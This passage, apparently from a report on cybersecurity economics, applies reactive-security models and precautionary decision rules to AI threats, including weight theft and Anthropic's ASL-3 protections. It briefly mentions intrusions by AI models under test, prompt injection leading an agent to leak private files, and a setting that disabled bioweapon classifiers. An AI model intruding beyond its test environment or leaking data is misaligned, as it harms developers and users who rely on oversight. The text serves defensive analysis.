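If attacks land at random, the company should spend everything on the repository, where spending is more effective. An attacker who can see this plan will attack the undefended database. Against that attacker, the company should make the two targets equally unattractive, which means spending twice as much on the database as on the repository. The even split in the last row is never the best choice.

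The company may not know which kind of attacker it faces. In this example, wrongly assuming random attacks costs it $2 million, compared with $1 million for wrongly assuming an adaptive attacker. The company should therefore concentrate its money only if it is more than two-thirds sure that attacks are random. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, found a similar imbalance using estimated terrorism losses for 47 US urban areas. Planning for an adaptive attacker was generally better even when a non-adaptive one was considerably more likely than not. Their model assumes that an adaptive attacker sees every defense and values the targets as the defender does, which may not be true of real attackers.

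Past attacks can also point to the wrong weakness, even if the record is complete. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, demonstrated this with a hypothetical record of attacks by two methods, here called X and Y:

| Attackers | Successes with method X | Successes with method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
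| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with Y as with X. X looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because skilled attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defenses against X, and if this pushes attackers toward Y, each group's success rate will roughly double. A company could make this mistake if its incident records list methods but not attackers' skill. AI could make the mistake more likely, because an amateur with a good AI tool may leave the same traces as an expert.

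Attackers also do research before they strike. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, one attack has a 60% chance of success and another has 30%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. Concentrating the defense budget on the likelier attack would reduce that attack's toll to 100,000, while dividing the money would reduce the toll of either attack to 200,000. But if the attacker can learn beforehand whether the likelier attack will work, there is a 40% chance that the attacker will find it won't and switch to the other. Concentrating then saves 540,000 lives on average, and dividing the money saves 576,000. The espionage group that had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product caught it was doing this kind of research, which AI makes much easier.

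Brown and Cox conclude that defenders should hedge against a range of choices the attacker might make, not just the one that seems most likely to the defender. Barry Ezell, whose work they had criticized, replied that they had only repackaged limitations he and his colleagues had already identified. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had not addressed their examples, and repeated that nobody can make valid probability estimates for actions that depend on information only the attacker has.

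### An algorithm that follows the attacks

Reactive spending means moving security money toward the weaknesses that observed attacks have used. It needs no forecast of the next attack, so it avoids part of Brown and Cox's objection. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) works out how well a defender could do by this method alone.

Barth and colleagues represent a company's systems as a map. Each point is something an attacker might control, such as a web server or a database, and each line is a route from one point to another. An attacker follows a series of routes and collects a reward at every point reached. The defender divides a fixed budget among the routes. Money spent on a route makes it more expensive for the attacker to use but never closes it. The same amount has less effect on a route with a larger attack surface, a measure of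 how hard the route is to defend. They compare this to walling off a hallway, since a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height.

The defender starts without knowing the routes or what the attacker wants, and then repeats these steps:

1. Wait for an attack and find out which routes it used.
2. Add 1 to the count for each of those routes, or less if the route has a large attack surface.
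3. Give every route attacked so far a weight of g^count, where g = 1 + √(2 ln n / (t + 1)), n is the number of routes attacked so far and t is the number of attacks.
4. Divide the whole budget in proportion to the weights. Routes that nobody has attacked get nothing.

The table applies the formula to five invented attacks on the invented company. Each attack uses one of three routes, and all three have an attack surface of 1.

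| Attack | Route used | Budget share afterwards: stolen passwords | Leaked access keys | Tampered software package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stolen passwords | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Leaked access keys | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | Leaked access keys | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| 4 | Leaked access keys | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| 5 | Tampered software package | 22% | 56% | 22% |

The first attack on every route meets no defense. After that, the defender adds budget to a route each time attackers use it and removes budget when they use another. The factor g shrinks as attacks accumulate, which keeps the defender from overreacting to the latest one.

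Barth and colleagues compared this defender with one who knows the whole map and the attacker's goals from the start but has to choose one plan and keep it. They proved that the attacker's average profit per attack exceeds what the best fixed plan would allow by at most:

B × √(ln N / 2T) + B × (ln N + m) / T

B is the budget, N is the number of routes on the whole map, T is the number of attacks, and m is the average of 1 divided by each route's attack surface. Both terms shrink toward zero as T grows. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and sees every allocation, and it doesn't require the attacker to behave rationally.

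T counts attacks, not years, so a company learns slowly about threats that rarely occur. For ten routes with an attack surface of 1, the formula gives:

| Attacks observed | Limit on extra profit per attack | Time needed at 50 attacks a year | Time needed at 6 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% of the budget | About 10 weeks | 20 months |
| 100 | 14% of the budget | 2 years | 17 years |
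| 1,000 | 4% of the budget | 20 years | 167 years |

The company has 50 credential thefts a year. In the earlier scenario with AI, it also faces six serious attempts a year on its model weights. Failed attempts count too, because the defender can learn a route from them. If the company learned only from successful thefts of weights, which happen once a decade, it would need a thousand years to observe 100.

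The same algorithm limits the attacker's return, meaning the rewards from all attacks divided by their cost to the attacker. That return approaches what the best fixed plan would allow, but the proof requires far more attacks. If all ten routes start outside the company, it takes about 78,000 attacks to guarantee that the return is at most twice that of the best fixed plan, and about 2.4 million to guarantee that it is within 10%. These are worst-case figures, and a real defender might learn much faster, but a company with a few dozen attacks on record can't rely on this guarantee.

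Reacting can work better than planning if the planner misjudges what the attacker wants. Suppose only one of a company's ten equally exposed systems contains anything valuable to attackers, and the company does not know which. A fixed plan would spread the budget evenly, so the valuable system would get only a tenth of it. A company that reacts to attacks learns from them which system is valuable. Software makers have a similar problem when they find five equally severe flaws, because attackers may only ever use one of them.

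The results depend on two conditions. First, no single attack can be catastrophic, because the defender has to survive to use what it learned. Barth and colleagues accept that reacting is a poor defense against catastrophes. Second, the budget has to be liquid, meaning that the defender can move money between defenses without losing any of it. Reassigning staff from firewalls to database access comes close to this, but equipment and long contracts do not.

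The algorithm also relies on observed attacks, so undetected intrusions don't affect how the budget is spent. It is designed to make attacks unprofitable, which doesn't necessarily keep the victim's losses low. A criminal who earns too little may give up, but an intelligence agency that wants a model's weights may accept a very poor return.

### The iterated weakest link

A defender who can react to attacks can still buy some defenses in advance. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore (2010) calculated how many to buy at the start and how many to leave until attackers reveal where they are needed.

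In the model, a defender owns an asset with 25 possible weaknesses, each with its own countermeasure. In every round, the attacker exploits the unprotected weakness that is cheapest to attack, if doing so is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs, but the defender has only estimates, which may rank the weaknesses in the wrong order. An uncertainty of 0 means the estimates are exact, and higher values mean larger errors.

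Böhme and Moore compared a static defender, who can buy defenses only once, with a dynamic defender, who can add more after each round:

| | Uncertainty 0 | Uncertainty 1 | Uncertainty 4 | Uncertainty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Static:** defenses bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | None | None |
| **Dynamic:** defenses bought in advance | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
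| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

The figure of 11 defenses at zero uncertainty is easy to check. The cheapest attack costs $15,000, each further one costs $1,000 more, and a successful attack causes a loss of $25,000. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, blocking the 11 cheapest attacks leaves only attacks that cost at least $26,000, which is more than the attacker would gain.

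At an uncertainty of 1, the static defender buys a twelfth defense to guard against its own mistakes. The dynamic defender buys only nine and suffers more attacks, but it still gets a better return because it spends less on weaknesses that nobody would have exploited. A breach therefore doesn't prove negligence, since accepting some attacks may be part of finding out where defenses are needed.

At an uncertainty of 4, the static defender knows so little about which weaknesses are cheapest to exploit that no set of defenses is worth its price. It buys none and suffers an attack in every round. The dynamic defender buys seven defenses in advance, closes other gaps as attackers reveal them, and suffers an attack in 15.7% of rounds. Barth and colleagues' algorithm would have bought nothing before the first attack. Even in a model that favors waiting, the best plan usually includes buying some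 defenses before any recorded attack justifies them.

The static defender can afford to give up because each attack costs the defender only $25,000, while its $1 million asset earns 5%, or $50,000, a round. It still makes $25,000 in a round with an attack. The invented company's $500 million loss from stolen weights would be equally bearable only if it were protecting an asset worth $20 billion.

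British banks had a similar experience when they replaced signatures with PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals moved faster than the banks had foreseen to foreign cash machines without the new protection and to purchases made without a card. Many banks later gave customers devices that check PINs for online transactions.

### Which AI threats fit

*The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) lists four conditions under which it is rational to underinvest at first in the iterated weakest link model. The defender can still invest after an attack, does not know which weaknesses attackers can exploit most easily, would survive a successful attack, and can upgrade its defenses without a large unrecoverable cost. AI threats meet these conditions to very different degrees.

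This approach works well for stolen credentials. Companies see many thefts, each one usually costs little, and staff can change passwords and permissions within hours. The exception is a credential that gives access to something far more valuable, like the stolen token that gave a criminal control of a victim's cloud systems. The approach works even better for attacks that run up the bill for an AI service, because the company can spot the attack from the bill and limit the loss with a spending cap.

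Letting observed attacks direct the budget partly suits attempts to copy a model by sending it huge numbers of questions. The developer has the logs, can watch for groups of suspicious accounts and can change usage limits quickly. But it cannot take back answers the model has already given, and by the time a pattern is clear, the copier may have most of what it wanted.

Prompt injection is harder to classify because the loss depends on what the AI system can access. A company can learn from attacks on a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours. An agent that can read private files and send messages might leak those files without anyone noticing, so the company would have the same defenses when the next attack came. Repairs can also be expensive if the weakness lies in the system's design. Heitzenrater and colleagues cite estimates that fixing a software problem once a system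 is in use costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as fixing it while developers are setting the requirements. At a factor of 100, waiting to fix a flaw until someone exploits it saves money only if the chance of exploitation is below 1%, even before counting the damage. An agent's permissions are therefore worth limiting from the start, while filters for particular injection techniques can wait until those techniques appear in attacks.

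This approach at first seemed poorly suited to intrusions by models under test, because the companies running the tests had not noticed them. It became better suited once OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search its own logs. When developers share incidents, each has more attacks to learn from. Cutting a test machine's internet connection also takes fairly little effort. However, past cases are a poor guide to future damage, because a more capable model could do much more harm in its first intrusion than earlier models did.

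Letting observed attacks direct the budget works worst for the theft of a leading model's weights, which is rare, might go unnoticed, and could do lasting harm to people outside the company. Some failed attempts may be visible, and they can help the company decide which routes to guard more heavily. But the company should not wait for a successful theft before deciding whether to defend the weights at all. Rules for catastrophic losses are a better guide to that decision.

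A company's size also affects whether it can wait for an attack before spending on protection. In the scenario model of ransomware, one successful attack on a small or medium-sized firm causes about $0.8 million in damage. A large company could survive that loss and learn from it, but a small one might have to close. The small firm may therefore need to buy protection in advance.

Speed may be the biggest problem. In both models, the defender gets a turn after every attack. But an attacker with AI agents could try hundreds of routes overnight, while a security team may need weeks to move staff and money. All of those attacks would meet the same defenses before the defender could respond. Reactive spending against automated attackers therefore works best where the response is also automatic, such as blocking an account or withdrawing a key.

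Barth and colleagues' benchmark also becomes easier to match when attackers change quickly, because a plan fixed in advance soon goes out of date. They found much the same results for a planner who can revise the plan a set number of times. But a company that wants protection from next year's attacks gains little from knowing that it did almost as well as a single plan over the last five years.

### Losses that fall on other people

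All of these calculations minimize the defender's own losses. Barth and colleagues count it as a success if a discouraged attacker attacks a different organization instead. Böhme and Moore point out that their model leaves out the public costs of insecurity, so skimping at first may be best for a defender but bad for everyone else.

Gordon, Loeb and others later added such costs to their model. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the loss L then includes both the company's private loss and the losses of other organizations and individuals. Suppose a theft of weights costs the invented company $500 million and outsiders another $2.5 billion, and that such thefts happen once in a hundred years. The $8 million measure that halves the rate would save outsiders $12.5 million a year but the company only $2.5 million, so the company would refuse it. Better data on attacks would not change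 that decision, because the company already knows the rate in this example and has no reason to count other people's losses.

A government could respond by requiring companies to spend a minimum amount on security. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, USENIX Security 2025) tests this idea in a simulation of ransomware with 5,000 companies, 50 criminal groups and 200 insurers. In each round, every company invests in security, buys insurance or does neither, whichever gives it the lowest expected loss. Each group then picks 100 companies at random and attacks those that look profitable, if it can afford to. A company that spends 1% of its wealth on security, roughly the real-world average, stops 28% of the attacks on it.

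With no required minimum, the companies lost everything in all 100 runs. Most of them spent nothing on security in the early rounds, and the average share of attacks they could stop fell from 28% to almost zero. Criminals profited from these poorly defended companies and could then afford to attack the well-defended ones too.

With a minimum of 1% per round, the companies still ended with nothing, although most of their wealth now went on security instead of ransoms. Attackers survived on small, weakly protected victims for about 700 rounds, by which time even the strongest companies had used up their wealth on defense.

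With a 2% minimum, the average company could soon stop more than 70% of attacks. The criminals had not yet built up enough money to attack companies this well defended, so attacks quickly ceased. The companies kept a sizable part of their wealth and spent less on security in total than they had with the 1% minimum. Minimums of 3% to 5% also ended the attacks, but the extra spending was wasted and total losses rose. Requiring every company to buy insurance instead made almost no difference, because it did not reduce the attackers' income.

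Hastings and Sethumadhavan attribute the losses under voluntary spending to poor coordination rather than poor decisions, since each company makes the choice that is best for itself. This is only partly convincing, because the companies look just one round ahead and ignore the protection that today's spending would give them later. Some of the benefit of a spending minimum may therefore come from forcing shortsighted companies to plan, and companies that planned further ahead might need less forcing.

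The 2% figure is not a target for real companies either. In the main simulations, companies never earn anything, so even slow losses eventually ruin them. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let wealth grow by 1% or more per round, the companies outgrew their losses while spending almost nothing on security. The researchers drew no strong conclusions from that version because its results were so sensitive to the growth rate. They also left out attacks that spread from one company to another. Including these would probably strengthen the case for a minimum. An AI developer whose tools run inside thousands of other businesses can pass a breach on to them, and its own incident record would not include most of the damage.

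## Spending before there is evidence: precautionary decision rules

A company that can't risk waiting for a first theft of its model weights has to choose a defense before it knows how often such thefts happen. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and the rules can lead to different decisions from the same numbers.

### Four rules for one purchase

The invented company's $8 million measure halves the rate of threat B. Since each theft loses $500 million, the measure saves an expected $250 million times the original rate. Its break-even rate, at which the expected loss it prevents equals its cost, is therefore 0.032 thefts a year, or about one every 31 years.

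Suppose the company has narrowed the true rate to two possibilities, once in 500 years (0.002 a year) and once in ten years (0.1 a year).

| Expected cost per year | Rate of 0.002 | Rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the measure | $1 million | $50 million |
| With the measure, including its price | $8.5 million | $33 million |
| Extra cost of choosing wrongly | $7.5 million (by buying) | $17 million (by not buying) |

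To maximize expected value, the company has to guess a probability p for the higher rate. The measure then saves $25 million with probability p and $0.5 million otherwise, and it is worth its price if:

25p + 0.5(1 − p) > 8, so p > 0.31

With a threshold of 31%, a company that guesses the probability is 25% should refuse the measure and one that guesses 35% should buy it, but five years without a theft can't show which guess is better. The threshold still makes the question easier, because people who disagree about the exact probability may agree that it is well below 31%.

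The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, does not require probabilities. The company compares the worst result of each option and chooses the least bad. Here the worst result is a loss of $33 million with the measure and $50 million without it, so the company buys the measure.

A weakness of maximin is that its answer depends on which possibilities the company lists. If the list includes the rule of three's upper bound of 0.6 thefts a year, the measure would save $150 million a year in the worst case, and the company should be willing to pay up to that amount, more than seven times its security budget. The answer also depends on whether the company compares average losses at each theft rate, as the figures above do, or losses in a single year. The worst outcome in a single year is a theft, which costs $500 million without the measure and $508 million with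 it. A company that applied maximin to single-year outcomes would therefore reject every defense that makes a theft less likely without ruling it out.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed a rule called minimax regret in 1951. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best choice for the true rate, and the company picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum regret is $7.5 million for buying the measure and $17 million for not buying it, so the company buys it.

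Minimax regret requires no probabilities, but in a choice between two options it gives the same answer as an expected-value calculation with a 50% chance of each extreme. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change its answer. Suppose the company could save $12 million a year by dropping other safeguards, which would triple the rate of B. At the higher rate, this would cost $105 million more than buying the measure. But at the lower rate it is the cheapest option, which increases the regret of the other two there. The maximum regret of buying the measure rises to $17.5 million, while that of doing nothing stays at $17 million, so under minimax regret the company should now do nothing.

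The rules differ most clearly in how much they would let the company pay for the same measure:

| Rule | Highest justified price per year |
|---|---|
| Expected value, 10% chance of the higher rate | $2.95 million |
| Expected value, 31% chance of the higher rate | $8 million |
| Minimax regret | $12.75 million |
| Maximin, applied to average losses | $25 million |

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy and is less precise. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, contains a weak form. It holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Strong forms put the burden of proof on whoever wants to pursue a risky activity. A well-known example is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998.

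Under the weak form, the company can't refuse the $8 million measure just because nobody has recorded a theft. It still has to decide whether the measure is cost-effective, which depends on the unknown rate of theft. Under a strong form, the company would have to show that its weights are safe before training the model. Halving an unknown rate would not show that, so the measure would not be enough.

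### When the list of threats is incomplete

Neither maximin nor an expected-value calculation can account for threat C, because its events are not on the company's list. The company could add an entry for "anything else", which the economist G. L. S. Shackle called a residual hypothesis, but it would have no way to know what probability to give it.

The economists Grant and Quiggin argue that people can find inductive support for believing that their list of possibilities is incomplete, both from past surprises and from watching others overlook things. They also show that the standard logical treatment of belief and awareness does not allow a person to believe this. A security team that has met a new kind of attack in each of the last five years has good grounds to expect another, even though it can't describe one.

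Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, use this reasoning to defend precaution as a rule of thumb for people who may face unfavorable surprises. The decision-maker first removes the options that are badly exposed to such surprises, then applies ordinary decision theory to the rest. The first step requires only a judgment about which options would do worst in a surprise, not a probability for each surprise.

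The simplest precautionary rule is to always keep things as they are. Grant and Quiggin consider that too strong, because it also rejects plans with little exposure to bad surprises. They would allow a plan that might go wrong in unexpected ways if something limits the loss, such as a fallback or a pilot project. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its code. It could give the agent access to the entire repository, or it could start with a copy of one small project and keep the ability to undo every change. The agent would be less useful under the second plan, but the company would not have to foresee how the agent might fail.

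This precautionary rule favors the status quo only where the status quo is safe from surprises. A laboratory that keeps its model weights on ordinary networked servers is already exposed to attack, so making no changes would be the riskier plan.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) addresses a related puzzle. People do not control which possibilities they have thought of, and a new one always surprises them, yet they seem to learn in which situations this is more likely to happen. For a security team, a payroll system that has barely changed in ten years is a less likely source of surprises than a group of agents that received new tools last week. The team can therefore put its general defenses around the agents without knowing what the surprises will be.

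### Defenses that work whatever the attack

A general defense doesn't depend on knowing how the attacker got in. Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, a measure it calls egress bandwidth control. The weights are a very large file, so a slow connection delays a thief far more than it delays an employee sending a document. A hypothetical 2-terabyte file would take about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second and about 18 days at 10 megabits per second. Defenders would have those 18 days to notice the transfer, whether the thief used a stolen password, a corrupted software package or a method nobody has identified. Anthropic's limits were preliminary when it announced them, and it expected to reach rates this low only over time.

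A defense designed for one route usually stops more thefts by that route than a general defense does. Suppose the invented company can spend its $8 million either on closing known routes, which would stop half of the thefts that use them and no thefts by other routes, or on a general defense that would stop 35% of thefts by any route.

| Share of thefts that use unlisted routes | Thefts the targeted measure prevents | Thefts the general measure prevents |
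|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 35% |
| 6% | 47% | 35% |
| 30% | 35% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% | 35% |

If thefts occur once in ten years and the list is complete, the general measure adds $7.5 million a year to the company's losses. It is better only if more than 30% of thefts would use unlisted routes. The estimate from the company's log was a 6% chance that the next incident would be of a new kind, which favors the targeted measure. But that figure covers all incidents, most of them minor, and adaptive attackers will turn to unlisted routes as the company closes the known ones. So 6% is probably too low for a determined thief, though nobody can say by how much.

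Defenses that limit the damage from an attack have the added advantage of improving the worst outcome. A measure that halved the loss from each theft would save as much on average as one that halved the rate of theft, but its worst outcome would be $258 million rather than $508 million, including the price of the measure. Even a company that applied maximin to actual events would therefore buy it. The company might also survive long enough to learn from the attack, which reactive spending requires.

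Such defenses are easier to find for some threats than for others. A company can limit the damage from a stolen credential by restricting what each credential can access. It cannot recall stolen model weights, so most general defenses against weight theft have to work before the copy leaves the company's network. These defenses also slow down honest staff, who have to share the same limited bandwidth.

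### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing and taking the precaution, so the principle forbids them all. People think it gives guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others, especially when one danger is vivid and easy to recall.

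The invented company would quickly run into this problem. If it required two people to approve any access to the weights, an engineer who spotted a break-in at night might lose time finding a colleague before shutting down the right server. If it delayed a model until it could prove the weights safe, customers would wait longer for a tool that might find flaws in their software. Because there are risks in both adopting these precautions and going without them, a strong precautionary principle would prohibit both.

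One reply restricts the principle to catastrophes. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin under three conditions taken from John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable results. Gardiner adds that those results must be realistic, since otherwise any imagined disaster would justify any expense. Sunstein has defended a similar principle for catastrophic risks, so the remaining dispute is mostly about where it applies.

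These conditions exclude threat A, because the company has a good estimate of it and can bear the losses. Threat B meets the first condition, and the third if a $500 million loss would bankrupt the company. The second is harder to meet, because the $8 million measure doesn't guarantee a minimum outcome. Half of the thefts would still happen, and one of them could bankrupt the company. Gardiner's argument better supports a measure that rules out the catastrophe or makes it survivable. To decide on the $8 million measure, the company still has to judge whether the rate of theft is above the break-even rate.

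Restricting the precautionary principle doesn't help if either taking or forgoing a precaution could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, argues, for example, that if one developer paused to add protections while its rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument may be right, but a company that makes it also profits from continuing, so there is reason to ask for evidence that pausing would be more dangerous.

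### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) call it the evidence dilemma in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment published in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. Evidence about AI's risks lags behind its capabilities, so a government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while one that waits may leave people unprotected against a serious danger.

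Waiting is often a poor way to get evidence. Suppose the invented company thinks there is a 31% chance that the higher rate for threat B is the true one. Buying the measure and not buying it then look about equally good, and the company decides to wait a year. If no theft occurs, the chance of the higher rate falls only to 29%. It would take about 14 years without a theft to bring it down to 10%. If the higher rate were the true one, going without the measure would cost the company an average of $17 million a year more than having it.

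Deliberately producing evidence can be worth much more than waiting for it. A test that revealed the true rate would let the company buy the measure only if it were worth the money. This would be worth up to 31% of $17 million, or about $5 million, for each year the answer remained valid. No real test is that good, but even a partial one, such as paying experts to attempt the theft, could be a better choice than waiting another year.

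However, the answer may soon be out of date. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" about biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, which was not strong evidence that the risk was high but meant Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that it was low. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models exist by the time such a study ends.

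In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should in turn help produce evidence faster. They recommend, for example, encouraging developers to evaluate models before release, monitoring harms afterward, and protecting outside researchers who test the systems.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Developers control much of the relevant data and can choose what to disclose. There is also more evidence about harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose 15 regulatory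 goals that would help governments learn about AI risks, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

Despite their titles, both papers argue that governments should require or encourage more evidence. They differ mainly over the burden of proof in the meantime. Casper and colleagues are surely right that a record built by the companies under scrutiny will be incomplete, and the gaps in the incident databases support them. But those gaps don't show that many incidents are missing or that a given restriction would prevent them. Their argument is therefore strongest for rules that produce evidence, which cost little if the danger proves small. It gives less support to expensive restrictions, which would need a separate argument.

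Some defenses also produce evidence. The plans Anthropic published in October 2024 for protecting more capable models included files of fake model weights to act as traps (Anthropic, 2026). Few people have an honest reason to open such a file, so each attempt is evidence of a possible theft. A company with several of these traps could begin to estimate how often thieves get as far as trying to open model weights, which it can't learn from a record of zero thefts.

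### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger protections than it was sure the model needed. It was following a policy from September 2023, when language models were still mostly used for chat. The policy made if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability.

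RAND's May 2024 report on securing model weights gave developers a common way to describe attackers. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and divides attackers into five classes, from an amateur with up to $1,000 to a top-priority state operation with up to $1 billion. Each of its five security levels describes the defenses that would probably stop one class. A developer can use these levels to choose which attackers to defend against without knowing how often any of them will attack.

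A model met the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Theft of the weights matters because it would let the thief bypass the developer's safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold that the ordinary protections sufficed, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on several such tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. This evidence did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic was still studying that question when it released the model. Anthropic did not base its case for the ASL-3 protections on any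 recorded attack.

The policy required the stricter safeguards unless Anthropic could establish that a model was far enough below the threshold. Like the strong precautionary principle, this rule placed the burden of proof on the developer, but failing to prove safety led to more protection rather than a ban. Anthropic also had a practical reason to act early, since it expected its first attempt to have faults and wanted to find them before the protections became necessary.

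Anthropic spent money on two kinds of protection. Classifiers, AI models trained to recognize harmful material, checked users' prompts and Opus 4's answers and blocked a narrow range of content. At first, they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards.

To protect its model weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data. Anyone who wanted access to them needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Company devices ran only approved software. About 5.2% of employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just above the 5% minimum that Anthropic had expected the standard to require.

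The ASL-3 standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and broad, untargeted state campaigns. It excluded the most capable attackers, which were states that specifically targeted Anthropic, along with about ten other groups of comparable ability. Days before activating the standard, Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request that access. That makes ASL-3 narrower than RAND's third level, which is meant to stop both cybercrime syndicates and insiders.

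Anthropic's reason, given in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* changelog, was that the weapons threat depended on large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them one. This is a sensible way to spend money on the weapons threat, but it does much less for a company whose main worry is a rival state that wants the model for itself.

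Anthropic has not published what the protections cost, so outsiders cannot calculate their break-even rate. It reported that the classifiers needed only "moderate" extra computing power, and concluded in February 2026 that it had put the whole standard in place at reasonable cost. The precaution was therefore fairly easy to defend under the weak principle, as a cost-effective measure against a possible catastrophe.

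The next levels would be much more expensive. RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach its fifth level. In the February review, Anthropic cited this as an example of what a company can't do alone. It replaced its commitments for higher levels with company plans and recommendations for the whole industry. It would also no longer stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (2026).

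Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on and made future cooperation between laboratories harder. The change also affects how far others can rely on a precautionary commitment before it is tested. Anthropic kept the part that proved practical and dropped the unconditional part before it had to act on it. It also kept narrower commitments, such as delaying a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

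ASL-3 remains in force. Anthropic had reserved the right to turn the protections off if Opus 4 did not need them, but precautions are hard to drop, and later models came closer to the threshold. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections. For future models, it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of specifying lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid". For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's fourth level, but promises only that its own such models will have protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

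Anthropic is also studying the drawbacks of stricter security. In 2025, it suggested that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. In updates to its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported in May that it doubted such isolation was feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built trial environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow its staff down, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Those measurements could eventually provide an estimate of the drawbacks for the calculation, even if the rate of theft stays unknown.

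The protections also had a gap that nobody had listed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled both the classifiers and the logging on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people could use the models there without the classifiers, and many of the firms that hired them could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers.

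After Anthropic discovered the gap, it used an AI model to search the conversations, and staff read the most suspicious ones that other records did not explain. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company's February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, so even careful probability estimates in it could not have covered them. Anthropic took the discovery as a sign that it was more likely to have other unknown gaps, which is the kind of induction that Grant and Quiggin describe.

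## How precautionary measures can be tested and withdrawn

Suppose the invented company buys its $8 million measure and then goes ten years without a theft of model weights. The security team will credit the measure, the finance department will say that nobody was trying to steal the weights, and the record will be consistent with both explanations. Anthropic could face the same dispute over its ASL-3 protections, which it adopted before it knew whether its model needed them.

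### Why measures accumulate

The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explained why quiet years don't settle such disputes. His argument has four steps:

1. An owner wants a system to avoid harm from now on, so "this system is secure" is a claim about the future.
2. A breach shows that a system was insecure. A year without a breach does not show that it is secure, because the breach may still come.
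3. To refute the claim "a system needs measure X to be secure", someone would have to find a secure system without X. Nobody can do that, because nobody can observe that a system is secure.
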